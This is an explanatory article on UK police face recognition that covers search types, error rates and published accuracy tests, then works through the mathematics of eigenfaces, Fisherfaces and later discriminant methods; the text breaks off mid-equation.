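# Police face recognition: discriminant projections, similar-looking people and civil liberties

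## How police search for a face

Face recognition software automatically compares photographs of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Police use it to identify people caught on camera and to find wanted people in crowds. The work began in the mid-1960s with Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the American firm Panoramic Research. People marked the features of each face by hand, and a computer compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. Even then, Bledsoe complained that heads turn and tilt, lighting and expressions change, and people age, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the National Academies, the main US scientific academies.

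Because of those changes, two photographs of one person can differ more than photographs of two people. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities the students did not know, and asked them to make one pile per person. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, and none made exactly two. They hardly ever put the two women in the same pile, but they mistook pictures of one woman for pictures of several. Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both faces sorted the same pack almost perfectly, so the pictures contained enough information for the task. The students lacked a sense of how each face varies from one picture to the next. A recognition system must likewise learn which differences between two pictures come from the person and which come from the light, the camera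 or the moment.

### From photograph to score

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, one brightness value for each pixel, usually between 0 for black and 255 for white. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Any two photographs then lie some distance apart. To find it, subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

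d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₀₀₀₀ − y₁₀₀₀₀)²]

The simplest recogniser gives a new photograph the name of the nearest stored one, but a change in lighting can make it choose the wrong person. Suppose two 10,000-pixel pictures show the same person, and the second is 20 levels brighter at every pixel. The distance between them is √(10,000 × 20²), or 2,000. A picture of a stranger, taken in the original light, might differ from the first by 50 levels in 1,000 pixels around the eyes and mouth. That distance is √(1,000 × 50²), about 1,581, so the recogniser would match the first picture to the stranger. Software can easily subtract an even change in brightness, but a lamp to one side is much harder to correct for, because it lights one cheek and throws the shadow of the nose across the other. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997), in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, cite an earlier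 finding that changes in light and viewing direction almost always alter a picture of a face more than a change of person does.

Police systems therefore compare embeddings rather than pixels. An embedding is a short list of numbers computed from a face, and many suppliers call it a template. The National Academies divide a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the picture, and may rotate and resize it. A feature extractor turns the result into an embedding. A comparator takes two embeddings and produces a similarity score, a single number that measures how close they are. The extractor does the hard part, while the comparator is usually a few lines of simple code.

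An example with embeddings of only two numbers shows the last step. One photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), a second photograph of the same person gives (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of somebody else gives (1, 0). One common way to score a pair is to multiply the matching entries and add the results. The two photographs of the same person score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the first photograph scores 0.6 against the stranger's. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Unlike Bledsoe's mouth widths, these numbers have no plain meaning. They are still personal data in a practical sense, because the National Academies note that a technician can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into a picture that somewhat resembles the original face.

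### One face against many

When police search for a face, the system compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe image) with every photograph in a stored collection (the gallery). This is called identification, and the person may not be in the gallery. Verification instead checks a claim about who someone is by comparing one face with one other, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph.

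British police search for faces in three ways, which *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government factsheet, illustrates with real cases. The oldest and most widespread is retrospective face recognition, in which police search using a stored image after the event. In one case, a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police searched using CCTV images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. A court later jailed him for life. The government's longer guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), adds that the search matched him to a custody photograph that was 14 years old.

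The gallery in a search like that is the Police National Database. All 43 forces in England and Wales contribute to it, as do police in Scotland and Northern Ireland. It holds about 19 million custody images, according to a government *Summary* (2025) of tests on its search software. In 2026, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, put the number of facial records at over 16.5 million. Officers take these pictures when they detain someone at a police station, so an arrest is enough to put a face in the collection. Forces search the collection about 25,000 times a month.

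In live face recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost films people walking through a public place, and software turns each face it detects into a probe. The gallery is a watchlist that police assemble for that operation. It may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and people who pose a risk to themselves or others. In London, an alert led the Metropolitan Police to a man wanted for two rapes and for an indecent assault committed in 2017. Watchlists are much smaller than the national database. The longest in a trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead had 4,868 people on it, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system deletes the data of passers-by who match nobody, and police destroy the watchlist after the operation.

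In the third kind, operator-initiated face recognition, an officer photographs a person and immediately searches for a match from a phone. South Wales officers used the app to identify a 15-year-old whom they had stopped because they believed he was missing. He had refused to give his name, so the gallery must already have contained a picture of him. Computer Weekly's *UK police plan national roll-out of facial-recognition phone app* describes that gallery as millions of custody images. In a policy on live cameras, Devon and Cornwall Police distinguish the two street uses by whether an officer has chosen to submit a particular face, as happens with the phone app.

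The kind of error to expect depends on whether a search is retrospective or live. In a retrospective search, the investigator has a reason to look for the person in a CCTV image, and there is a fair chance that the person has a custody record. A live camera scans everyone who passes. POST counted 4.6 million faces scanned by live systems in England and Wales during 2024, against 252,798 retrospective searches, and nearly all the faces scanned live belonged to people who were not on a watchlist.

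### Ranked lists and thresholds

A search gives each picture in the gallery a similarity score. The system can then return the most similar faces, say the top 20 or the top 200, as a ranked candidate list. Or it can return only the faces, if there are any, that score above a fixed value called the match threshold. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the largest tests of these algorithms, calls the first method "investigation" and the second "identification". Many systems combine the two and return a short list of candidates who all score above a threshold.

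Without a threshold, a search always returns a ranked list of candidates, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. Everyone on the list is then innocent, which is tolerable only if whoever reads it knows this can happen. A threshold lets the system return nobody, but it will sometimes do so when the right person is in the gallery. Live systems need a threshold. They return at most one candidate, because an officer has to decide what to do while the person is still in sight.

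Different suppliers' thresholds use different scales. The Holyhead trial used 0.64 with one algorithm, and some police deployments have used 55 with another, so judging how strict a system is requires counting its mistakes, not just looking at its threshold.

### Counting mistakes

Four rates are the main measures of face recognition accuracy. Two of them apply to single comparisons. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. The other two apply to whole searches. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return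 someone.

Suppose a gallery holds one photograph each of 100 people. A tester submits one new photograph each of ten people in the gallery, along with 20 photographs of outsiders. Nine of the ten people score above the threshold against their own gallery photograph. One outsider scores above the threshold against somebody in the gallery. No other comparison between different people does.

| Rate | Count | Result |
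|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 9 of 10 searches for insiders | 90% |
| FPIR | 1 of 20 searches for outsiders | 5% |
| FNMR | 1 of 10 same-person comparisons | 10% |
| FMR | 1 of 2,990 different-person comparisons | about 0.03% |

The 2,990 comparisons come from the 20 outsiders, each compared with 100 gallery pictures, and the ten insiders, each compared with the 99 pictures of other people. The same mistake is therefore a 5% error or a 0.03% error, depending on whether the tester counts searches or comparisons, and the gap widens as the gallery grows. An accuracy figure for a police system means little unless the reader knows which was counted.

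For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. With no minimum match score, the right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and the software could not process the photograph in the remaining one. This suggests the ranking is close to perfect for clear photographs like these, which are much easier for the software than CCTV images.

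The testers also searched for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, none of those searches returned anyone, so the FPIR was zero, but the TPIR fell to 91.9%. The software had ranked nearly all of the people it missed first, but withheld them because their scores were too low. At 0.7, the TPIR rose to 99.8%, but 32.6% of the searches for absent people returned a wrong person. When a police force sets the threshold, it is therefore choosing between missing more people who are in the gallery and returning more wrong matches for people who are not.

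Testers of live systems count each walk past the camera as one search, and often call the FPIR the false alert rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff close to 4,000 times. With a watchlist of 180,000, far longer than any police force has used, and a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers when their pictures were on the list. When their pictures were off the list, it gave seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%, all set off by three people. False matches are concentrated among people whose faces happen to resemble one on the list, and these people will set off the alarm again the next time they walk by.

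### Where the embedding comes from

The search described above depends on the extractor, which has to give nearly the same numbers to pictures of one person and different numbers to pictures of different people. For faces, the idea of choosing the numbers with that aim goes back to Fisherfaces, a method that Belhumeur and colleagues published in 1997. It looks for combinations of pixels that vary a lot between people but little among pictures of the same person.

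Police systems today are deep neural networks, programs that pass a picture through many layers of simple arithmetic and get their settings from training on very large numbers of example photographs. The National Academies date the change to 2014, after which suppliers largely dropped their older techniques. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement Investigations* (2025), a position paper from IDEMIA Public Security, which sells to British police, describes training on several images of each person alongside images of many others. The algorithm learns what stays the same across one person's pictures and what distinguishes them from other people's. The 1997 method had the same aim but used far less data and a much less flexible kind of function.

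Changes in viewpoint or lighting alter the raw pixels of a face image more than a change of person does. A deep network can reverse this. In the experiments of *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), a change of person moved a network's similarity scores much more than a change of viewpoint or lighting did. Viewpoint and lighting still had some influence, however, and they began to dominate the scores when the researchers made each face less distinctive by moving it towards the average.

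A trained network has millions of settings, and nobody can tell from them why it placed two faces close together. Fisherfaces computes its embedding in steps that a person can follow line by line. Belhumeur and colleagues tested it on 330 photographs of five people from Harvard and 160 photographs from Yale, and made no claim about how it would compare with other methods on much larger collections.

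## Fisher's discriminant and the Fisherfaces method

Fisherfaces improved on an earlier method, eigenfaces. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) proposed that method and listed criminal identification among its possible uses. Both methods compute an embedding by projection. They get each number in the embedding by multiplying every pixel by a fixed weight and adding the results, with a different set of weights for each number. If each photograph is a point in a cloud, a set of weights defines a direction through the cloud, and the weighted sum measures how far along that direction each point lies. The two methods differ only in how they choose the directions.

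### Eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland averaged a set of training photographs pixel by pixel and subtracted this average face from each one. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has one weight per pixel, so a computer can display it as a picture. The picture looks like a ghostly face, lighter or darker than plain grey wherever the training faces differ.

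In symbols, let x₁ to x_N be the N training photographs, each a column of pixel values, and let μ be their average. The total scatter matrix is

S_T = Σ (x_k − μ)(x_k − μ)ᵀ

This is a square table with one row and one column for every pixel. The diagonal entries measure how much each pixel varies, and the others measure how much two pixels rise and fall together. For a direction w of length 1, the spread of the projected photographs is wᵀS_T w. The directions that PCA finds are eigenvectors of S_T, meaning that they satisfy S_T w = λw, and this is where eigenfaces get their name. The eigenvalue λ is the spread along its direction.

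For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, S_T is a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, which was too large to handle. But 16 photographs can differ from their average in at most 15 independent ways, so Turk and Pentland used a 16 by 16 matrix, with one row and one column for each photograph, and recovered the same eigenvectors from it.

A small number of directions can describe a face quite well. Sirovich and Kirby had rebuilt 115 photographs of white men from 40 eigenfaces with an error of about 2% per pixel, and their work on compressing pictures gave Turk and Pentland the idea for their method. Recognition needs less detail than reconstruction, so Turk and Pentland often used only seven eigenfaces, which reduced each face to seven numbers. Their software gave a new face the name of the person whose numbers were nearest, or labelled it unknown if nobody's were near enough. Yambor's *Analysis of PCA-Based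 and Fisher Discriminant-Based Image Recognition Algorithms* (2000) works through the arithmetic with four nine-pixel pictures, each reduced to three numbers. A fifth picture is at a distance of 18 from the one it most resembles and at least 296 from the others.

To test the method, Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three lighting conditions, three head sizes and three head orientations. They trained the software on one picture per person, all taken under the same conditions, and tested it on the rest. It named 96% of the pictures correctly when the lighting changed, 85% when the orientation changed and 64% when the size changed. To avoid naming anyone wrongly, it had to label 19% of the pictures unknown for lighting, 39% for orientation and 60% for size. A stricter match threshold in a police search likewise leaves more faces unidentified.

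The effect of lighting depends heavily on how far the lamp moves, so the 96% figure may understate it. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, photographed 25 men without beards or glasses, once lit from the left and once from the right. Comparing the raw pixels failed for every man, because his two pictures differed more from each other than either did from any other man's picture in the same light. The researchers then tried 107 ways of processing the pictures before comparing them, such as reducing them to outlines, and even the best failed for 20% of the men.

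PCA cannot correct for changes in lighting, because it ignores the names attached to the training pictures. It keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most, whether that variation comes from different people or from different lighting. Some researchers had suggested discarding the three leading directions, hoping that these captured the lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues found that this helped, but thought those directions probably captured other variation too, so discarding them may also remove information that identifies people.

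### Two kinds of scatter

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), the British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced a better way to choose directions. He worked with the lengths and widths of the petals and sepals of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) explains that Fisher wanted the weighted sum of the four measurements that makes the gap between two species' averages as large as possible relative to the variation within each species. The best single sum for all three species puts 148 of the 150 flowers in the right group, although its weights were calculated from those same flowers. *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (Fisher, 1938) described the technique as a way to tell apart any chosen classes, including the two sexes. It is now usually called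 linear discriminant analysis (LDA). In face recognition, each person is a class, and the photographs of that person are its members.

Suppose each photograph has only two pixels, one at the corner of the mouth and one on the brow. Three photographs of person A have the values (0, 1), (4, 0) and (8, 2), with the mouth pixel first. Three of person B have the values (1, 5), (5, 4) and (9, 6). The mouth pixel changes a lot from one picture to the next, as it would if people smiled and talked, but its average is nearly the same for A and B. The brow pixel changes little within each person's pictures and is clearly higher for B.

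Comparing raw pixels goes wrong here too, because A's third picture, (8, 2), is closer to B's third picture, (9, 6), than to either of A's other pictures.

LDA begins by measuring how much each person's pictures vary around that person's own average. A's average is (4, 1), so A's pictures deviate from it by (−4, 0), (0, −1) and (4, 1). B's average is (5, 5), and B's pictures happen to have exactly the same deviations. Over all six pictures, the squared deviations of the mouth pixel add up to 64 and those of the brow pixel to 4. Multiplying the two deviations for each picture and adding up gives 8, because the brow pixel tends to rise a little when the mouth pixel does. These numbers make up the within-class scatter matrix, here with its two rows in brackets:

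S_W = Σ over people i, Σ over their pictures x, of (x − μ_i)(x − μ_i)ᵀ = [[64, 8], [8, 4]]

where μ_i is the average picture of person i. The between-class scatter matrix measures how far these averages lie from the overall average μ, which is (4.5, 3). Each person counts in proportion to N_i, the number of pictures of that person, which is three for both A and B:

S_B = Σ over people i, of N_i (μ_i − μ)(μ_i − μ)ᵀ = [[1.5, 6], [6, 24]]

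Adding the two matrices gives the total scatter matrix, S_T = [[65.5, 14], [14, 28]]. Total scatter always equals the variation within people plus the variation between them, and PCA uses only this total.

In this example the first principal component is about (1, 0.33), so it weights the mouth about three times as heavily as the brow. It accounts for 75% of the total scatter but does not separate the two people. A's pictures project to 0.3, 4.0 and 8.7, and B's to 2.7, 6.3 and 11.0, so their pictures alternate along the line. A new picture of B with the values (8, 5) would project to 9.7, closest to a picture of A.

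### The Fisher criterion

LDA looks for the direction w that makes this ratio as large as possible:

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

The numerator is the scatter along w between people, and the denominator is the scatter along w among images of the same person. When an embedding needs several numbers, the directions become the columns of a matrix W, and the criterion is |WᵀS_B W| / |WᵀS_W W|. The bars denote the determinant, which grows with the volume of the cloud of projected points.

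At the best direction, a small change in w leaves the ratio unchanged. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

(wᵀS_W w) S_B w = (wᵀS_B w) S_W w

and dividing both sides by wᵀS_W w leaves

S_B w = λ S_W w

with λ equal to J(w). This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. It has several solutions, and since λ is the very ratio that LDA maximises, the best direction is the solution with the largest λ.

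With only two people, w can be computed directly, because S_B w always points along the line joining their averages. This means w must be proportional to S_W⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A), where S_W⁻¹ is the inverse of S_W. In the example, μ_B − μ_A is (1, 4) and S_W⁻¹ is [[4, −8], [−8, 64]] divided by 192. Their product is (−28, 248) divided by 192, which is proportional to (−7, 62). The length of w does not matter because it cancels out of the ratio. As a check, S_B w is (361.5, 1446) and S_W w is (48, 192), and the first is 7.53 times the second in both entries.

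The table compares this direction with three others.

| Direction (mouth, brow) | Person A | Person B | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component, (1, 0.33) | 0.3, 4.0, 8.7 | 2.7, 6.3, 11.0 | 0.12 |
| Line joining the two averages, (1, 4) | 4, 4, 16 | 21, 21, 33 | 2.26 |
| Brow pixel alone, (0, 1) | 1, 0, 2 | 5, 4, 6 | 6.00 |
| Fisher's direction, (−7, 62) | 62, −28, 68 | 303, 213, 309 | 7.53 |

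Fisher's direction relies almost entirely on the brow. It gives the mouth a small negative weight because the brow pixel's value tends to rise with the mouth pixel's in both people's pictures, and subtracting a little of the mouth cancels part of that rise. The new picture of B that PCA placed next to A projects to 254 on Fisher's direction, close to B's average of 275 and far from A's average of 34.

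Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, show that PCA and LDA are closely related. Because S_B equals S_T minus S_W, maximising J is the same as maximising the total scatter along w while holding the within-person scatter along w fixed. PCA also maximises the total scatter along w, but holds only the length of w fixed. The two methods can therefore give the same direction, if people differ most in the direction in which all the pictures vary most, but they can also give directions at right angles to each other. In the example the angle between them is 78 degrees.

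For c people, LDA gives an embedding of at most c − 1 numbers, which means one for two people and 15 for 16 people. Two averages lie on a line, and three lie on a plane. In general, the differences between each person's average and the overall average add up to zero when weighted by that person's number of pictures, so the last difference follows from the rest and at most c − 1 are independent. In any direction at right angles to all these differences, the averages coincide and λ is zero.

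### Too many pixels, too few pictures

The shortcut above requires the inverse of S_W, but S_W has no inverse for real photographs. The deviations of one person's pictures from their average add up to zero, so five pictures of a person supply at most four independent deviations. With N pictures of c people, the rank of S_W (the number of independent directions in which it records variation) is therefore at most N − c. Yambor's LDA example has 12 pictures of nine pixels in two classes. Here N − c is 10, more than the number of pixels, and S_W has an inverse. The two classes project to 254–259 and 409–415. For photographs with 10,000 pixels, S_W could have an inverse only with more than 10,000 training pictures.

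With fewer pictures, there are directions along which no person's pictures vary at all. The bottom of the ratio is then zero and the ratio is infinite, but this apparently perfect separation may be an accident of having few pictures. If we remove the third picture of each person in the example, A's two remaining pictures both give 4 along the direction (1, 4) and B's both give 21, so the within-person scatter is zero. But A's missing picture gives 16, which is nearer to 21 than to 4, so the recogniser would identify it as B. Liu and Wechsler (2002) point out in *Gabor Feature Based Classification Using the Enhanced Fisher Linear Discriminant Model* that this problem, called overfitting, is a general weakness of LDA on faces, where a collection usually has many people and few pictures of each.

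Fisherfaces deals with the missing inverse in two steps:

1. Use PCA to reduce each photograph from thousands of pixels to N − c numbers. In that smaller space S_W has an inverse.
2. Use LDA to reduce the N − c numbers to c − 1.

With 30 pictures of five people, PCA can find at most 29 directions. It keeps 25 of them, dropping the four with the least spread, and LDA then reduces the 25 to four. PCA does little harm here because it keeps almost all the variation, including lighting, and LDA then removes what is unwanted. The two steps combine into a single set of weights for each of the four numbers, so recognising a new face takes only four weighted sums of its pixels. Ghojogh and colleagues describe another way to make S_W invertible, which is to add a small constant to its diagonal.

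It may seem surprising that weighted sums can cope with a moving lamp at all. The reason lies in how matt surfaces reflect light. If no part of the face is in shadow, the brightness of a point on a matt face is

E = a (n · s)

where a is how much light the skin reflects there, n is the direction in which the skin faces, and s gives the direction and strength of the lamp. Since s consists of three numbers, every picture of a still head is a mixture of three basic pictures, whatever the lamp does. Lighting can move the face's point around in only three of the thousands of dimensions, and the others are free for telling people apart. Real faces cast shadows and shine, and their expressions change, so the rule fails in some regions. Belhumeur and colleagues designed Fisherfaces to give those regions little weight.

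### Tests with a moving lamp

The 1997 experiments compared Fisherfaces with Eigenfaces, correlation and the linear subspace method. Correlation, the simplest, evened out brightness and contrast and then picked the most similar training picture. The linear subspace method used the three-picture rule directly by storing three basic pictures for each person and measuring how far a new picture lay from the closest mixture of them.

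For the first experiments the researchers used photographs from a robotics laboratory at Harvard. Five people had each held their head still for 66 pictures while the main light came from different directions, in steps of 15 degrees. The researchers trained each method on the 30 pictures with light from within 15 degrees of the camera, then tested it with the light further to the side. These are the shares of pictures that each method misnamed:

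| Method | Numbers per picture | Up to 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 10 | 0% | 4.4% | 41.5% |
| Eigenfaces without the first three | 10 | 0% | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Correlation | 29 | 0% | 0% | 33.9% |
| Linear subspace | 15 | 0% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Fisherfaces | 4 | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |

Of the 65 pictures at 45 degrees, Fisherfaces misidentified three and eigenfaces 27, a large difference even for a test with only five people. The linear subspace method misidentified six, and a gap of three pictures is too small to rank it against Fisherfaces. But it needed more than three times as much storage and three times as much time as Fisherfaces.

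In a second experiment, the training set also included pictures with the light at 75 degrees, and the test pictures had it at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Fisherfaces made one mistake in 195 pictures. PCA with ten eigenfaces misidentified 11.1%, 33.9% and 20.0% of the pictures at the three angles, so training on extreme lighting did not solve its problem with lighting. The extra pictures add to the total scatter, and PCA keeps the directions with the most scatter. LDA uses the same pictures to reduce the variation that lighting causes between pictures of the same person.

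### Tests with changing expressions

The second set of photographs came from Yale and varied in more ways. Sixteen men and women, some with facial hair, each sat for ten pictures: with and without glasses, with a lamp in three positions, and with happy, sad, sleepy, surprised and winking expressions. People who did not wear glasses borrowed a pair. The researchers centred and cropped the pictures by hand in two versions. The close crop ran from brow to chin and left out the outline of the head, which the full-face version included along with some background.

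To make the most of so few pictures, they held out one at a time, computed the weights from the others, and checked whether the nearest remaining picture was of the same person. They also tested beforehand how many eigenfaces worked best, so the rival method was tested at close to its strongest.

| Method | Errors, close crop | Errors, full face | Numbers per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherfaces | 7.3% | 0.6% | 15 |
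| Eigenfaces without the first three | 15.3% | 10.8% | 30 |
| Linear subspace | 21.6% | 15.6% | 48 |
| Correlation | 23.9% | 20.0% | 160 |
| Eigenfaces | 24.4% | 19.4% | 30 |

The linear subspace method, which had nearly matched Fisherfaces in the Harvard tests, now did little better than correlation because it models changes in lighting but not in facial expression. LDA requires only labeled images showing how each person's appearance varies, not a model of what causes the variation.

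The most striking figure, 0.6% (about one mistake in 160 pictures), is also the least trustworthy. In the full-face version, LDA gave heavy weight to the pixels along the outline of the head. The outline was an excellent clue because each person had sat for all ten pictures in one session, with the same hair and a simple background. Belhumeur and colleagues warned that the error rate would have been much higher, and perhaps worse than with the close crop, if hairstyles or backgrounds had varied. They had already noticed in the Harvard pictures that including the outline helped only when the background was uniform. Turk and Pentland had the same problem in 1991 and dealt with it by fading out the edges of each picture. The 7.3% is a better guide for police work, since a custody photograph can be many years older than the CCTV image it has to match.

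### What the weights keep and discard

Each Fisherface has one weight per pixel, so the weights show which parts of a face the method relies on. In the Yale pictures, the area around the mouth had little weight because it changes a lot with expression. The nose, cheeks and brow stayed much the same across each person's pictures and had more weight. The two-pixel example gave the same result, with a weight of 62 on the brow and −7 on the mouth.

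The variation that the method discards depends on how the researcher sorts the training pictures into classes. Belhumeur and colleagues took 36 of the Yale pictures, half of them with glasses, and defined two classes, "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses", instead of one class per person. They classified each person's pictures using weights computed only from other people's pictures. LDA has only one direction when there are two classes, and its error rate was 5.3%. PCA with ten directions had an error rate of 52.6%, which is no better than guessing. PCA ignores the classes, so its directions are the same for either task. With LDA, differences that help to tell people apart become unwanted variation when the task is to detect glasses.

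LDA can learn to discount only the kinds of variation in its training pictures. In the 1997 experiments, the researchers did not try to handle turned heads. They also assumed that another system had already found and aligned the face, and they expected the face detectors of the time to fail under the harshest Harvard lighting.

In the 1997 identification tests, every test picture showed one of the five or 16 people in the training set. In a police search, the person in the probe image may not be in the gallery. The 1997 tests included no such people, so they give no false positive identification rate. A police search also needs weights that work for people whose pictures were not used to choose them. Belhumeur and colleagues conjectured that the weights would, because a direction that suppresses variation in one group of faces should suppress it in others. The glasses experiment gives this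 some support, but on a much easier task than identifying a person.

They left open whether the method could cope with changes in lighting if it had seen some people under only one light. This is the case for anyone whose only stored picture is a custody photograph. One picture does not deviate from its own average, so it adds nothing to S_W, and the system must learn how that person's face might change entirely from pictures of other people.

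## From Fisherfaces to the systems police use now

Belhumeur and colleagues ended their 1997 paper by asking how well Fisherfaces would extend to large databases. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early methods never became accurate enough for government use. Government users typically want a system that misses fewer than 5% of true matches and accepts at most 0.1% of false ones.

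Police photographs are hard for Fisherfaces. A custody gallery may hold only one or two pictures of a person, and people on CCTV are often looking away from the camera. A turned head or a cast shadow changes a picture in ways that weighted sums of pixels cannot cancel. The people police search for are also not the people whose pictures were used to set the weights. Over the following decade, researchers worked on these problems mostly one at a time.

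### Too few pictures of each person

Fisherfaces starts by using PCA to shrink the pictures until the within-class scatter matrix S_W has an inverse. This can discard directions along which no person's pictures vary, although Fisher's ratio is infinite wherever people differ along such a direction. Belhumeur and colleagues also wrote down the opposite approach, without reporting any results for it. It keeps only the directions with no within-person scatter, and chooses those with the most between-person scatter:

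maximise |WᵀS_B W| subject to S_W W = 0

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2000), in *A new LDA-based face recognition system*, developed this idea into what is now known as null-space LDA. The null space of S_W is the set of directions that S_W multiplies to zero. Chen and colleagues built on a version of Fisher's ratio that other researchers had proposed in 1992,

wᵀS_B w / (wᵀS_B w + wᵀS_W w)

which has the same best directions but can never exceed 1. Every direction in the null space along which people differ at all scores exactly 1, whether they differ a lot or hardly at all, so the ratio gives no way to choose among them. Between-person scatter has to break the tie. Chen and colleagues proved that this needs only familiar tools: project every picture into the null space, where all pictures of one person land on the same point, and apply PCA to the result.

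The two-pixel example from the previous section shows the risk. With only two pictures each of A and B, null-space LDA would produce the direction (1, 4), and projecting onto it would misidentify A's third picture as one of B's.

Lu, Plataniotis and Venetsanopoulos, in *Regularization Studies on LDA for Face Recognition*, proposed a compromise called regularised LDA. Ordinary LDA can divide each number in the embedding by the square root of the within-person scatter λ along that direction, which gives more weight to directions where pictures of the same person vary less. With two or three pictures per person, some values of λ come out close to zero by chance, and dividing by their square roots inflates noise. Regularised LDA divides by √(η + λ) instead, where η is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose two directions have λ values of 0.0001 and 0.25, in units where the between-person scatter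 is 1. Without η, their weights are 100 and 2. With η at 0.25, the weights are 2.0 and 1.4, so the first direction no longer dominates the second.

They tested this on 1,147 pictures of 120 people, each picture with 17,154 pixels. These are the shares of test pictures that each method named correctly:

| Training pictures per person | Eigenfaces | LDA, η = 0 | Regularised LDA | Best η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
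| 2 | 59.6% | 38.9% | 70.4% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 76.9% | 79.7% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 67.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 0.016 |
| 5 | 68.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.0001 |

With two pictures per person, LDA without the constant did much worse than eigenfaces, which does not use the names on the pictures. With five pictures per person, the constant hardly mattered. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best score for each method, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

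With only one picture per person, LDA cannot learn how pictures of the same person vary, so the researchers added the mirror image of each training picture. Regularised LDA then correctly identified the person in 56.7% of the test pictures, against 47.5% for eigenfaces without mirror images. It was still wrong more than four times in ten, with only 120 people to choose from.

Liu and Wechsler dealt with the small values of λ by keeping only as many principal components as they could before the within-person scatter became too small. They also replaced raw pixels with the output of 40 Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of five sizes and eight orientations. Using 62 numbers per face, their method recognised all the test faces in a set of 600 pictures of 200 people. The pictures were all frontal, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on CCTV. Better input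 to the projection evidently helped, but Dai and Yuen pointed out in *Face recognition by regularized discriminant analysis* that maximising Fisher's ratio does not necessarily give the best recognition.

### Variation that weighted sums miss

PCA and LDA use only the way pairs of pixels vary together. Yang, in *Face Recognition Using Kernel Methods*, argued that much of the useful information in a face lies in relationships among three or more pixels, such as those along an edge or a curve. One way to include such relationships is to add products of pixels to the list of numbers before applying LDA. For two pixels, the list (x₁, x₂) could become

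φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

A picture of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million such products, too many to handle directly. Kernel methods avoid computing them. For this φ, multiplying two long lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the square of what the short lists give, so φ(x)·φ(y) = (x·y)². If x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the short lists give 3 + 2 = 5, whose square is 25, and the long lists give 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. LDA can work from these sums alone, so there is no need to compute the long lists.

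Yang tested kernel Fisherfaces on two small collections of pictures. On 165 pictures from Yale, kernel Fisherfaces made 10 mistakes and ordinary Fisherfaces made 14. On 400 pictures of 40 people from AT&T, the kernel method made five mistakes and the ordinary method six. The kernel method did better on both collections, but the differences were only four pictures and one picture.

Kernel methods have a more serious problem for police. The embedding of a new face is

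Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

where k is the kernel, here (xᵢ·x)², and the sum runs over every training picture xᵢ. A system with five million training pictures would have to compare each new face with all five million before it even began to search the gallery. The researcher also has to choose the kernel in advance, so the method can bend the boundaries between people only in ways the researcher has provided for.

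### Same person or different people?

Classical LDA produces numbers but gives no rule for combining them or for deciding how close two sets must be to count as the same person. *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Ioffe, 2006) addressed this by treating the people in the training set as a sample from a population, which lets the system make inferences about people outside that set.

Prince and Elder (2007), in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis for Inferences About Identity*, developed a similar model. It describes picture j of person i as

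x_ij = μ + F h_i + G w_ij + ε_ij

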